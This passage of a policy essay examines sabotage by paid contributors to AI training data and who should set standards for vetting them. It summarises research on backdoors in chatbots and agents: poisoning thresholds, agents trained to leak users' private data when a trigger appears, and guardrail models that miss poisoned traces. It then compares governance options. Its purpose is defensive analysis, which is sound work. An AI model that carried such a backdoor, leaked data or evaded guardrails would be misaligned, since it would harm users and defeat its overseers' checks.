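The calculation assumes that colluders get items independently of one another. This fails when contributors choose their own tasks, as on projects where they take work from a shared channel. The 100,000 items need 300,000 labels, of which the colluders supply 15,000. If they can place exactly two of their accounts on each item they target, they decide 7,500 items, or 7.5%, which is more than the 5% they would decide if each item had one label and no vote. Random assignment is therefore as important as the number of voters. The platform also has to know that three accounts belong to three people, which is doubtful where people buy and sell accounts.

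None of this protects a demonstration made by one person. If 5% of accounts collude and everybody records the same number of tasks, colluders make 5% of the recordings, and there is no other recording to check theirs against. A second recording of the same task doesn't help much, because the two accountants may reasonably do the steps in different orders, and the agent trains on both recordings.

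### Checks that suit long demonstrations

Behavioural signals are easy to collect for any kind of work. The platform should follow up when a contributor submits an eight-hour task after 20 minutes, or when two accounts submit the same unusual wording. Shared mistakes are another signal. If two people work independently and are each wrong 5% of the time, they should both be wrong on about one item in 400. If they are both wrong on one in 50, they may be copying, or one person may be running both accounts. The items may also be hard, so the platform should compare the pair with other people who did the same items.

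Expert review is the best of these checks for a recording, because a bookkeeper can see that an entry has no invoice to support it. If a reviewer watches a random 10% of submissions and recognises such an entry 80% of the time, a contributor who makes one in each of 20 submissions has an 81% chance of being caught at least once. Someone can then check the rest of his work. But if the sabotage looks like normal work and the reviewer recognises it only 5% of the time, the chance of catching him falls to under 10%.

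AI graders can read every step of every submission, as one did in the OpenCUA project. But running the same model three times doesn't provide three independent opinions, because the runs are likely to miss the same problems. A submission can also contain text that influences the model grading it.

| Check | Short labels | Long demonstrations | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold tasks | Cheap and effective | Expensive, but a planted error can test one skill | Sabotage in situations that the tests don't cover |
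| Several people per item | Effective with random assignment | Usually too expensive | Collusion |
| Reliability statistics | Useful if each person labels many items | Too few comparable answers | A mostly honest saboteur |
| Behavioural signals | Catch rushing and copying | Catch copying and false hours | Careful sabotage |
| Expert review | Best kept for samples and disagreements | The most informative check | Harm that resembles normal work |
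| AI graders | Can check everything | Can check every step | Harm that depends on context |

### The early experiments on preference labels

The harm from a bad submission that checks miss depends on how much bad data it takes to change a model. Researchers first studied this for chatbots in 2023 and 2024 by tampering with preference labels. The models they used are now old and small, but the results still help explain which parts of training are easy to corrupt.

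In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a contributor who planted a backdoor that would unlock harmful answers. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt the scoring model that learns from the labels. Its accuracy at preferring the safer answer fell from about 75% to 44%, but only when the backdoor's signal was present. The backdoor generally needed about 5% of the data to survive the whole training process and corrupt the chatbot, though 3% was enough for a backdoor limited to one harmful topic.

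In the voting example, random colluders decided 0.7% of items, more than the share that corrupted this scoring model but less than the share that corrupted the chatbot. The comparison is rough because Rando and Tramèr assumed that whoever wrote a request, including the attacker, also chose the answer. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels. They note that having different people write the requests and choose the answers would make the process more robust.

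*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack with a more commercial motive, making a chatbot praise or criticise things such as Coca Cola and Pfizer. The attack worked by adding poisoned pairs equal to only 1% to 5% of the original data. In most experiments, a single round of training doubled how often the chatbot produced the answers the attacker wanted. Baumgärtner and colleagues considered detection ineffective because the poisoned answers closely resembled normal ones. Training the scoring model and the chatbot on separate data weakened the attack.

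Choosing which labels to corrupt also makes a difference. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) flipped 5% of labels to make a chatbot long-winded, which raises customers' bills when they pay by length. The chatbot gave longer answers than a clean model 73% of the time when the flipped labels were selected for that purpose, against 57% when they were random. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with selected flips and to 13.7% with random ones, so the more effective attack was also harder to notice. However, selecting the labels required access to the whole dataset, which an ordinary contributor wouldn't have.

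### Poisoned demonstrations for agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can take actions. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents on traces that secretly taught them by example to send the user's private information to an outside server when a certain signal appeared. They tested the agents on simulated customer service and websites. A small number of poisoned traces made the agents leak information in over 80% of cases where the signal appeared.

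For customer service, the clean data was 4,000 traces. Adding 40 poisoned traces had no effect, adding 80 made the agent leak about 1% of the time, and adding 100 (2.5% of the clean data) made it leak 97% of the time. Because the jump from 80 to 100 is so steep, and the threshold could easily be different for another model or task, 80 can't be treated as a safe number. On the websites, the smallest number of poisoned samples with any effect was 225 out of about 45,000, and 454 (1%) produced leaks in 99% of cases.

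The agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer looking at success rates would see nothing wrong. When Boisvert and colleagues taught an agent to go to an attacker's website instead, it did so 69% of the time but completed only 5% of its tasks, which would be much easier to notice.

They then tried to find the poisoned traces with four guardrail models, which are AI models trained to flag unsafe text or behaviour.

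| Guardrail model | Poisoned web traces caught | Clean web traces flagged | Poisoned customer-service traces caught | Clean customer-service traces flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most poisoned traces, but mainly because it flagged so many traces overall. Customer-service records are full of addresses and card details, which triggered flags even in clean traces. At these rates, 4,000 clean traces and 100 poisoned ones would produce about 2,080 flags, eight of them correct.

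The attack also worked when nobody tampered with the traces directly. Developers sometimes have a strong AI agent explore websites or tools and use its traces to train a smaller one. Boisvert and colleagues manipulated the environments the strong agent explored, and the resulting data passed two rounds of checking by AI judges. One guardrail model caught 69% of the poisoned web traces with no false alarms, but it missed several hundred, more than the 225 that had been enough for some effect. Someone who builds practice environments for a platform could therefore corrupt an agent without recording any demonstrations.

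Another defence, Watch the Weights, looks for unusual activity linked to the changes that training made inside a model. Boisvert and colleagues tested it on a different case, where a developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, which is little better than flagging everything. The defence compares the model's activity with a sample of normal behaviour, and the available samples didn't match the agents' real tasks closely enough.

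These experiments have limits. The models had between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading commercial models. AI models generated the traces, so nobody tested whether a human saboteur could get such traces past a platform's reviewers. The agents also had a tool that could send data out, and the researchers made sure that the signal appeared. Larger models were no safer within the range tested. With 5% poisoning, the smallest model leaked data 47% of the time, and the three larger ones nearly always did.

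### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In the *Malice in Agentland* experiments, more training on clean data mostly failed to stop backdoored models from leaking data. They still leaked it more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean samples. Boisvert and colleagues also put a poisoned agent through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing clean tasks. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but its leak rate stayed at 99.6%. The reward depended only on the result, so nothing discouraged the agent from leaking data along the way. A rubric that checks only whether the ledger balances would have the same weakness.

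A more targeted treatment works better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense for developers who suspect a backdoor but don't know what triggers it. The researchers installed a second, known backdoor, then trained the agent to drop it, hoping that the unknown one would go too. Across 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors, but only about 36% when the attacker had installed several together. The training that followed removed almost all the remaining original backdoors, bringing the original attack's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

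This is the most encouraging result among the agent studies, but a developer whose model had an unknown backdoor couldn't tell whether it was among the 35 or the five. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original signal in a model that had stopped acting on it.

Backdoors can also enter much earlier, during pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the web text from which they trained models from scratch, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The most effective form of the backdoor survived every later stage of training, and the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test requests. With a different kind of trigger, the figure was only 10.5%. Ordinary tests of ability didn't reveal either backdoor. Screening contributors can't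 prevent this attack, because the poisoned text comes from the internet. Hu and colleagues assume that the data used in later training is usually privately curated and safe, which is optimistic given how some of it is collected.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable to attack. Hu and colleagues found that attacks worked better as models grew, while Rando and Tramèr saw no clear effect of size. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran their own comparison in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and found that attacks' success depended heavily on the particular model and didn't rise steadily with size. They also found that defences designed for one stage of training rarely worked against attacks at another, and that entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour. A developer therefore needs to test the finished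 agent even if every contributor was honest.

### What has happened on commercial platforms

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on models they controlled. The documented problems on commercial platforms are cruder, such as the gibberish in Scale AI's Bulba programme and the trade in accounts. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan mention malicious workers who sabotage projects for financial gain, but they mainly describe people who click through tasks as fast as possible to get paid. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a paid contributor planting a backdoor in a commercial agent.

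That is only mildly reassuring, because the experiments suggest that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal such a backdoor, and a company that found one would have little reason to announce it. Platforms rarely publish how many people check each submission or how many bad ones get through, so outsiders can't compare the experimental thresholds with real practice. Developers should treat this kind of sabotage as feasible and its frequency as unknown.

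### Defences that remain

A provenance record helps a platform trace the effects of sabotage, though it won't detect the sabotage itself. If a reviewer finds one suspicious ledger, the platform should be able to list everything the contributor submitted, who approved it, which accounts share a device or payment details with the contributor, and which training runs used the submissions. Later training may not remove a backdoor, so the safest remedy is often to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the bad data and retrain it without that data. Without these records, a developer would have to discard every submission or guess which ones to remove.

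Limiting how much data any one person supplies makes an attack harder. With a limit of 40 traces per contributor, a saboteur in the customer-service experiment would have needed three accounts to submit the 100 traces used in the successful attack. The limit matters most for short recordings, because one person can make 100 five-minute recordings in a little over eight hours, while 100 eight-hour recordings would take 20 weeks of full-time work.

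The limit should probably cover both the number of submissions and their share of the data. Rando and Tramèr's results suggested that the percentage mattered more than the number, but Boisvert and colleagues cite other research which found that attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of samples. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, provide some theory for preference labels. For a simplified type of model, they prove that an attacker who wants to produce one exact result must flip at least

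$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

labels, where $\lVert g \rVert$ measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from that result, and $\beta$ is a training setting. If this number is larger than one contributor's allowance, he can't get that exact result alone. The proof doesn't cover large commercial models, or contributors who write new requests as well as labelling them.

A limit on each person's share of the whole dataset can still let one person supply most or all of the data on a particular subject. An expert might supply 0.5% of all recordings but every recording of a particular payroll program, so the limit should also apply within each subject. This may be impossible in small professions. If a project has only 12 suitable tax specialists, each would supply more than 8% of the tax data even if they all contributed equally, and the developer would have to pay for more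 review instead. Rubrics need a different rule, because a single rubric scores every attempt at a task. A second person should approve each rubric, and the platform should choose that person at random.

Tests of the trained agent come last, and they must measure more than success rates. If the signal for a backdoor appears in one ordinary task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of including it. A developer could improve those odds by replaying situations from the submissions, since a poisoned demonstration normally contains the signal. The developer could also train two agents on submissions from different halves of the contributors and have a person review any cases where the two act differently. This would be expensive and would need testing on agents before anyone relied on it.

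Developers can also limit the damage a missed backdoor can do. An agent that can connect only to approved addresses can't send a customer's details to a stranger's server. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting files or emailing the information through an approved account, so blocking one route isn't enough. For an accounting agent, the developer could require a person to approve any payment to a new supplier, even if the agent seems trustworthy.

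## Who should set the standards

The main standards for online work protect contributors from low pay and harmful clients, while the main laws on advanced AI deal with the finished model and the company that made it. A platform deciding whether a virologist may explain a failed experiment gets little help from either, so it has to write its own rule, and most platforms don't publish theirs.

### What existing rules require

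Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and campaigners. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) asks companies to pay a local living wage, pilot each project, choose suitable workers, give clear instructions and answer workers' questions. The guideline on choosing workers comes closest to screening, asking companies to match tasks to people's skills and avoid entry requirements that are irrelevant, onerous or potentially identifying. A company following it would check that the virologist knows virology, but would have no instruction to consider whether her answer was dangerous. The company might also hesitate to ask for her passport, because that would identify her.

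A later draft, Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024), lists questions for a company to ask a platform before hiring it. They include how the platform recruits people, how often it checks their understanding, whether it tracks their keystrokes, and how many of them left because of poor performance or misconduct. None of the questions concerns sabotage, stolen files or dangerous knowledge.

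Fairwork, a research network backed by the University of Oxford and the WZB research centre in Berlin, scores platforms on how they treat workers. To earn full marks under Fairwork's *Cloudwork (Online Work) Principles* (2024), a platform must warn workers about a job's risks before they accept it, penalise clients who endanger them, and let them refuse work without losing their rating. These rules would have helped the Outlier contributors who encountered disturbing material without warning. But the rules protect the person doing the task, so a platform could meet them all and still send out a task that taught an agent to blackmail strangers.

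Fairwork also has principles for AI companies, with a stricter rule on tasks. A company without safeguards against trauma must turn down projects that involve disturbing material. The principles allow persistent screen tracking only where it is strictly necessary and proportionate, so a platform using it to catch account sharing would have to show that a less intrusive check wouldn't work. Fairwork forbids discrimination based on location and political or other opinions, which would make it hard to exclude whole countries or to hire only people who agree with the developer.

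University ethics boards have no say over most commercial training, and they wouldn't fill the gap even if companies volunteered for review. Under American federal rules, boards are supposed to weigh the risks to research participants but not the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A board following those rules could consider whether the virologist understood her contract, but not whether somebody might eventually use the agent to make a pathogen.

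The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from, how they selected it and how they looked for unsuitable sources. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the Act also has rules on collecting and labelling data and on preventing poisoning. It doesn't require anyone to check a contributor's background or review a task before sending it out.

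A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its measures against insiders also include checking training data for signs of tampering, which is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring checks on submissions. However, the background checks wouldn't cover an accountant working from home, who can't access the weights even though her recordings help determine them.

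The most demanding new measure in the United States is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to describe their safety procedures to requiring them to show that the procedures work.

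The Act's framework and audit rules do not require vetting of contributors or tasks. The audit covers internal controls, so an auditor might ask how a developer checks the data it buys, but the rules don't specifically require this. They cover a platform only if it trains frontier models itself. Surge AI's estimated revenue is more than twice the threshold, but selling training data doesn't make it a frontier developer.

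Many of the harms screening is meant to prevent are also too small for the Act to cover. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An agent that cheated 100,000 pensioners out of $5,000 each would cause $500 million in losses, probably in many separate incidents. The definition also excludes information publicly available in a substantially similar form. It is unclear how that would apply to an expert's selection of the few public facts that matter.

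California passed two related laws in September 2026. The first (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The second (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people from selling the audits the law covers from 2029. An accountant could therefore have to register before auditing an agent in California, but the requirement wouldn't apply to training the agent.

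President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same month. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for problems such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor, and give a board committee oversight of the whole process. None of the four mentions contributors or the tasks they receive.

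| Instrument | Who follows it | Duty to vet contributors | Duty to vet tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI guidance | Companies that choose to | Match skills to the task | Pilot projects for clarity and fair pay |
| Fairwork principles | Companies that want a good score | None | Warn workers, and refuse disturbing work without safeguards |
| University ethics review | Mostly academic researchers | None | Protect the people taking part |
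| EU AI Act | Developers | None | None, but some duties on data |
| EU code, security chapter | Developers that sign it | Only people who could reach the weights | None, but lists checks for tampering |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit rules | Very large developers | None | None |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | None | None |
| White House accord | Six companies | None | None |

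A standard on contributors could gain legal force quickly if somebody wrote one. The Illinois framework, for example, must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and accepted industry practice. The best-known international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, includes controls on suppliers and on recording where data came from, but gives companies a lot of freedom to choose the actual checks. Anthropic is certified under it. Writing in *AI Ethics*, the newsletter writer sixpeas searched the company's public documents and found no sign that the certificate covered data labelling, though a quick search can't establish what the certifier examined.

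### How gene-synthesis companies and banks screen customers

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Most large ones compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens, have a scientist review any match, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. The companies wrote the first common rules through a consortium they founded in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance a year later. In 2024 the White House moved to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In 2025 the next administration ordered officials to revise that policy.

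The companies pay for the screening and pass on what they can in their prices, so a company that skips it can charge less than the others. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 had shipped them. Splitting the order got it past the screening, and a client can get a harmful project past task review in much the same way, by dividing it into innocent pieces.

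Governments wrote the rules for banks. The US has required banks to help detect financial crime since 1970, and an intergovernmental body, the Financial Action Task Force, sets recommendations that more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. A bank must identify its customers, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious transactions without telling the customer. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the US to breaking such rules and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

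Banks pay for anti-money-laundering checks, which also cause fees and delays for ordinary customers. The benefits are harder to see. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure leaves out crimes that the checks deterred, but it is low for such an expensive system. Banks have also closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as companies that send money to Somalia, because checking them cost more than they brought in. If a government fined platforms heavily for admitting one saboteur but did nothing when they rejected 2,000 innocent people, platforms would have the same reason to stop accepting contributors from whole countries.

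Binding rules solve the problem of undercutting. Suppose a platform adds an hour of expert review, at $75, to an eight-hour demonstration that costs $600. The demonstration's price rises by 12.5%, and a developer that can't see the difference in quality may go to a cheaper rival. If every platform has to do the review, a careful platform won't lose business to rivals that skip it.

Banks and gene-synthesis companies are a poor model for what a platform has to check. Software can compare a DNA order, which is a string of letters, with a list of dangerous sequences. No comparable list exists for ways to mislead a pensioner, or for accounting entries that balance a ledger without explaining anything. Platforms also have to make moral judgments that banks and gene-synthesis companies don't, such as whether it is kind to tell a dying patient everything.

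Gene-synthesis customers also differ from contributors because they receive something hazardous rather than supply it. They are more like somebody asking the finished agent for help with a virus. A bank's customer is more like the client who posts tasks, because a platform arranges work for the client without necessarily knowing what it is for. The banking practice of finding out who really owns a company would therefore be more useful for vetting clients than for vetting accountants. American law also protects banks that share suspicions about money laundering with each other. Similar protection could help platforms recognise a client who has spread one harmful project across several of them.

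### Five possible rule-makers

Only developers can learn what a submission does to an agent. The Trump administration generally wants to leave safety to them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

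But a developer that needs the virologist's answer to finish its product is poorly placed to decide whether the answer is too dangerous to buy. The accord's remedy is an outside auditor, who assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A weak control could also pass the audit. For example, if a company's only control on stolen files is a box in which contributors promise that they own everything they upload, an auditor could find that it works as intended because the box appears every time, even if some contributors lie.

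Developers could agree on stricter rules so that none gains an advantage by being lax, but such an agreement creates a legal risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord's planned meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared requirement to delete pathogen data would probably be easier to defend than a shared list of banned contributors, because the list could shut people out of the whole market.

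Platforms know more about the contributors, and may also see the same accountant work for several developers. iMerit, which sells data labelling, makes a commercial version of this argument by advertising its background checks and expert review. It describes an unnamed logistics company that had to discard a dataset because it included children's faces taken from public images, and claims that a supplier with proper checks would have caught the problem before collection. The story is part of an advertisement, and outsiders can't verify it.

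Platforms earn money by delivering submissions, so they lose revenue on each one they reject. Scale AI's Bulba programme showed how badly screening can go when a platform needs people quickly. A developer can counter this by writing checks into its contract and refusing to pay for work that fails them, but only if it knows which checks to ask for and will pay for them. In Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line*, AI developers complain that data labelling has no transparency, while suppliers wish that buyers had more realistic expectations when they set prices. Both complaints are fair, but neither side has much reason to change before the other does.

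**Contributors and their professions** know from experience what good work looks like. A bookkeeper recognises an unsupported entry, and a penetration tester knows that the job starts with written permission. Some professions also have a code of conduct and a body that can expel people who break it. Fairwork argues more generally that workers should have power over platforms. To earn its top mark for representation, a platform must be run by its workers, deal formally with a union or similar body, or at least open talks with one.

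But professions have their own interests. Accountants may not want an agent to learn accounting, and a professional body could write rules so strict that almost nobody would be allowed to teach the agent. It would be safer to ask professions what a sound demonstration includes, and have outsiders review the answer, than to let them decide who may give one.

Individual contributors could also report bad projects, but existing standards protect them only partly. Under Fairwork's AI principles, confidentiality agreements must not stop workers from reporting health and safety concerns. This may not protect someone who reveals that a project is teaching an agent to defraud strangers. A standard for AI training should cover that case explicitly.

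**Independent standards bodies** don't sell submissions or train agents, and they can bring together people who otherwise meet only in negotiations. California's new laws rely on a similar idea. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, supported both bills as a "thoughtful and durable framework". The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presents independent evaluation as a way for California to act when the federal government won't.

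The final version of SB 813 gives the state less control than an earlier draft. In that draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis, a new state commission would have written minimum and advanced safety standards. Under the law that passed, an agency considers existing standards and convenes working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

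Independence also depends on who takes part and who pays. Partnership on AI drafted its questions for platforms with input from a group of people who, it says, work at AI developers. Fairwork consulted workers, unions and platforms about its principles, but its own teams vote on changes. California's approved auditors may take fees from the companies they assess, though the fee can't depend on the result. A company may still be more likely to rehire an auditor who was lenient the year before.

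A standards body also can't force anyone to comply. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing* reports that most of the 16 leading platforms in Fairwork's 2025 ratings fell short of basic labour standards, but a poor rating doesn't stop a platform from operating. Buyers can give a standard some force by requiring it in contracts, and courts can by considering it in lawsuits. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence when someone sues over harm from an AI system, though it doesn't settle the case.

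**Governments** can force everyone to follow a standard, and elected ones can claim to represent people who have never heard of Mercor. The case for government standards has some unexpected supporters. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should come through democratic institutions, according to Fortune (2026). MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for action at every level of government when he signed the audit bills.

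Officials know less about training than developers do, and they can be just as secretive. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models, but the government didn't publish the framework behind it. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, released a coalition letter asking Trump to publish it. Voters can hardly hold a government accountable for rules they can't read. Details that would help someone make a weapon should stay secret, but the procedure for making and appealing decisions can be public.

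The gap in knowledge matters less if the law doesn't specify every check. It could require developers to keep provenance records, review certain dangerous topics and show an inspector what they did, while letting experts revise the methods. Banking law already gives banks some freedom in how they look for suspicious transactions.

A government's limited reach is a more awkward problem, because contributors may live in other countries. CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn’t Know About* describes existing rules on data work as insufficient and uneven between regions. But a government can reach contributors indirectly by regulating the companies that buy from them. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws in California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models people there can use, so they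 apply to practically every major developer. If Illinois added a rule on contributors, it could change how platforms screened a chemist in Nairobi, even though that chemist can't vote in Illinois. Governments can at least avoid making conflicting demands. Another bill from the Illinois General Assembly proposed to accept a developer's safety plan if the developer agreed to follow the EU code's safety requirements.

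| | Knowledge of the risk | Conflict of interest | Legitimacy among people who disagree | Reach across borders | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Best on effects in the agent | Severe, because they want the data | Weak | Wide, through contracts | Strong over platforms, weak over themselves |
| Platforms | Best on contributors | Severe, because they sell the data | Weak | Wide | Can ban people, but rarely clients they depend on |
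| Contributors and professions | Best on good practice | May protect their own jobs | Good within the profession | Mostly national | Only where a body can expel members |
| Standards bodies | Depends on who shares information | Depends on who pays | Depends on who has a vote | Wide | Weak without buyers or law |
| Governments | Often limited | Political and economic pressure | Strongest at home, weaker abroad | Wide where the market is large | Strongest |

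These weaknesses differ enough that dividing the job may make sense. Governments could require a minimum level of checking and proper records, and a standards body with members from the professions could write the methods. Developers and platforms would still do the checking, since they have the information, but they wouldn't decide how much was enough. This arrangement would be slower than letting each company choose, so it would need a way to ban a newly discovered danger within days.

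### Where everyone needs the same rule

A common minimum standard is easiest to justify when one careless platform can undo the others' work. If nine platforms refuse instructions for a biological weapon and the tenth buys them, the refusals achieve very little. A rule against buying such instructions would not impose one group's morality on the rest, because countries with very different politics already agree on the principle. Nearly all countries have joined the treaty banning biological weapons, and about 80 have joined a convention that requires them to outlaw breaking into computers without permission.

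A single rule about how frankly an agent should speak to a dying patient is much harder to defend. One developer can reward full disclosure, another can reward asking the family first, and hospitals can choose between them. If either developer is wrong, the mistake affects its own customers. A universal rule would spread any mistake to everyone and treat many decent families' view of kindness as unacceptable.

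The answers to some contested questions vary by country. Under American rules, a debt collector who phones someone more than seven times in seven days about one debt is presumed to be harassing them. An agent working in the US has to respect that limit, but a rubric shouldn't treat it as a universal ethical standard, because another country might reasonably choose three calls or ban automated calls altogether.

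Somebody has to decide which questions count as safety questions, and it is tempting to define safety too broadly. A company could label criticism of its products unsafe, and a government could do the same with advice on organising a strike. Anyone proposing a common limit should have to name the harm, explain how the material would contribute to it, and win support from people who disagree with one another about other moral questions. A limit on strike advice would fail that last condition almost everywhere that people could speak freely.

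Safety rules still involve value judgments. People who agree that nobody should build a biological weapon may disagree about how much vaccine research to give up to reduce that risk. This is a reason to keep the minimum narrow and review it regularly. Outside the minimum, a developer can take a position on a contested question, as long as it publishes that position and doesn't reject contributors merely for disagreeing.

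### A penetration tester demonstrates an intrusion

A developer that wants an agent to test hospital networks might ask a penetration tester to record herself breaking into a copy of a hospital's records system, downloading fictional patients' files and deleting the logs that would reveal the intrusion. Security testers sometimes do all three for clients who want to know whether their staff would notice an attack.

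If the developer decides, it will probably accept the recording. It can keep the practice network isolated and measure whether the agent has become dangerous. It also benefits from a more capable agent, and may later use the recording to train a public model that the tester knows nothing about.

The platform would check her qualifications and the client's identity, then probably accept too. It has no good way to judge the deleted logs, because the risk depends on who will use the agent, and the developer may not have told the platform who that is.

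The penetration tester's profession would ask her for written permission and a list of permitted targets, and might want both shown at the start of the recording. It could allow her to delete logs if the system's owner had agreed. If she used a real client's network without consent, a professional body could expel her, but in most countries she could keep working because penetration testers generally don't need a licence.

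A standards body would probably insist on an isolated copy of the system and invented patients, much as METR does for its test tasks. It might accept the intrusion task for training widely used agents but restrict the log-deletion task to agents that only approved security teams can operate. It could publish its reasons, but the developer would be free to ignore them.

If governments set the standards, the result depends on the government. Laws against computer intrusion mainly punish access without permission, so working on an authorised copy is normally legal. The Illinois Act wouldn't prevent the recording, but it would require the developer to assess whether the finished model could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack without human supervision. A less scrupulous government might order the same demonstration for use against journalists and forbid the tester to mention it.

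A common safety minimum could settle most practical questions. It would ban the use of live systems without the owner's permission, require invented data, and require that the agent learn to check its permission before it acts. Testers could accept those rules whether or not they would work for the army.

It wouldn't settle whether the army should have the agent, so testers would still need to know about any military use and be free to refuse the work.

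The deleted logs are a borderline case. Defenders need practice against attackers who hide, but an agent that has learned to hide is also more useful to a criminal. Two careful standards bodies could disagree about them. A cautious rule would keep that part of the recording out of the public model until the developer had trained a separate copy on it and measured how much better the copy became at avoiding detection.
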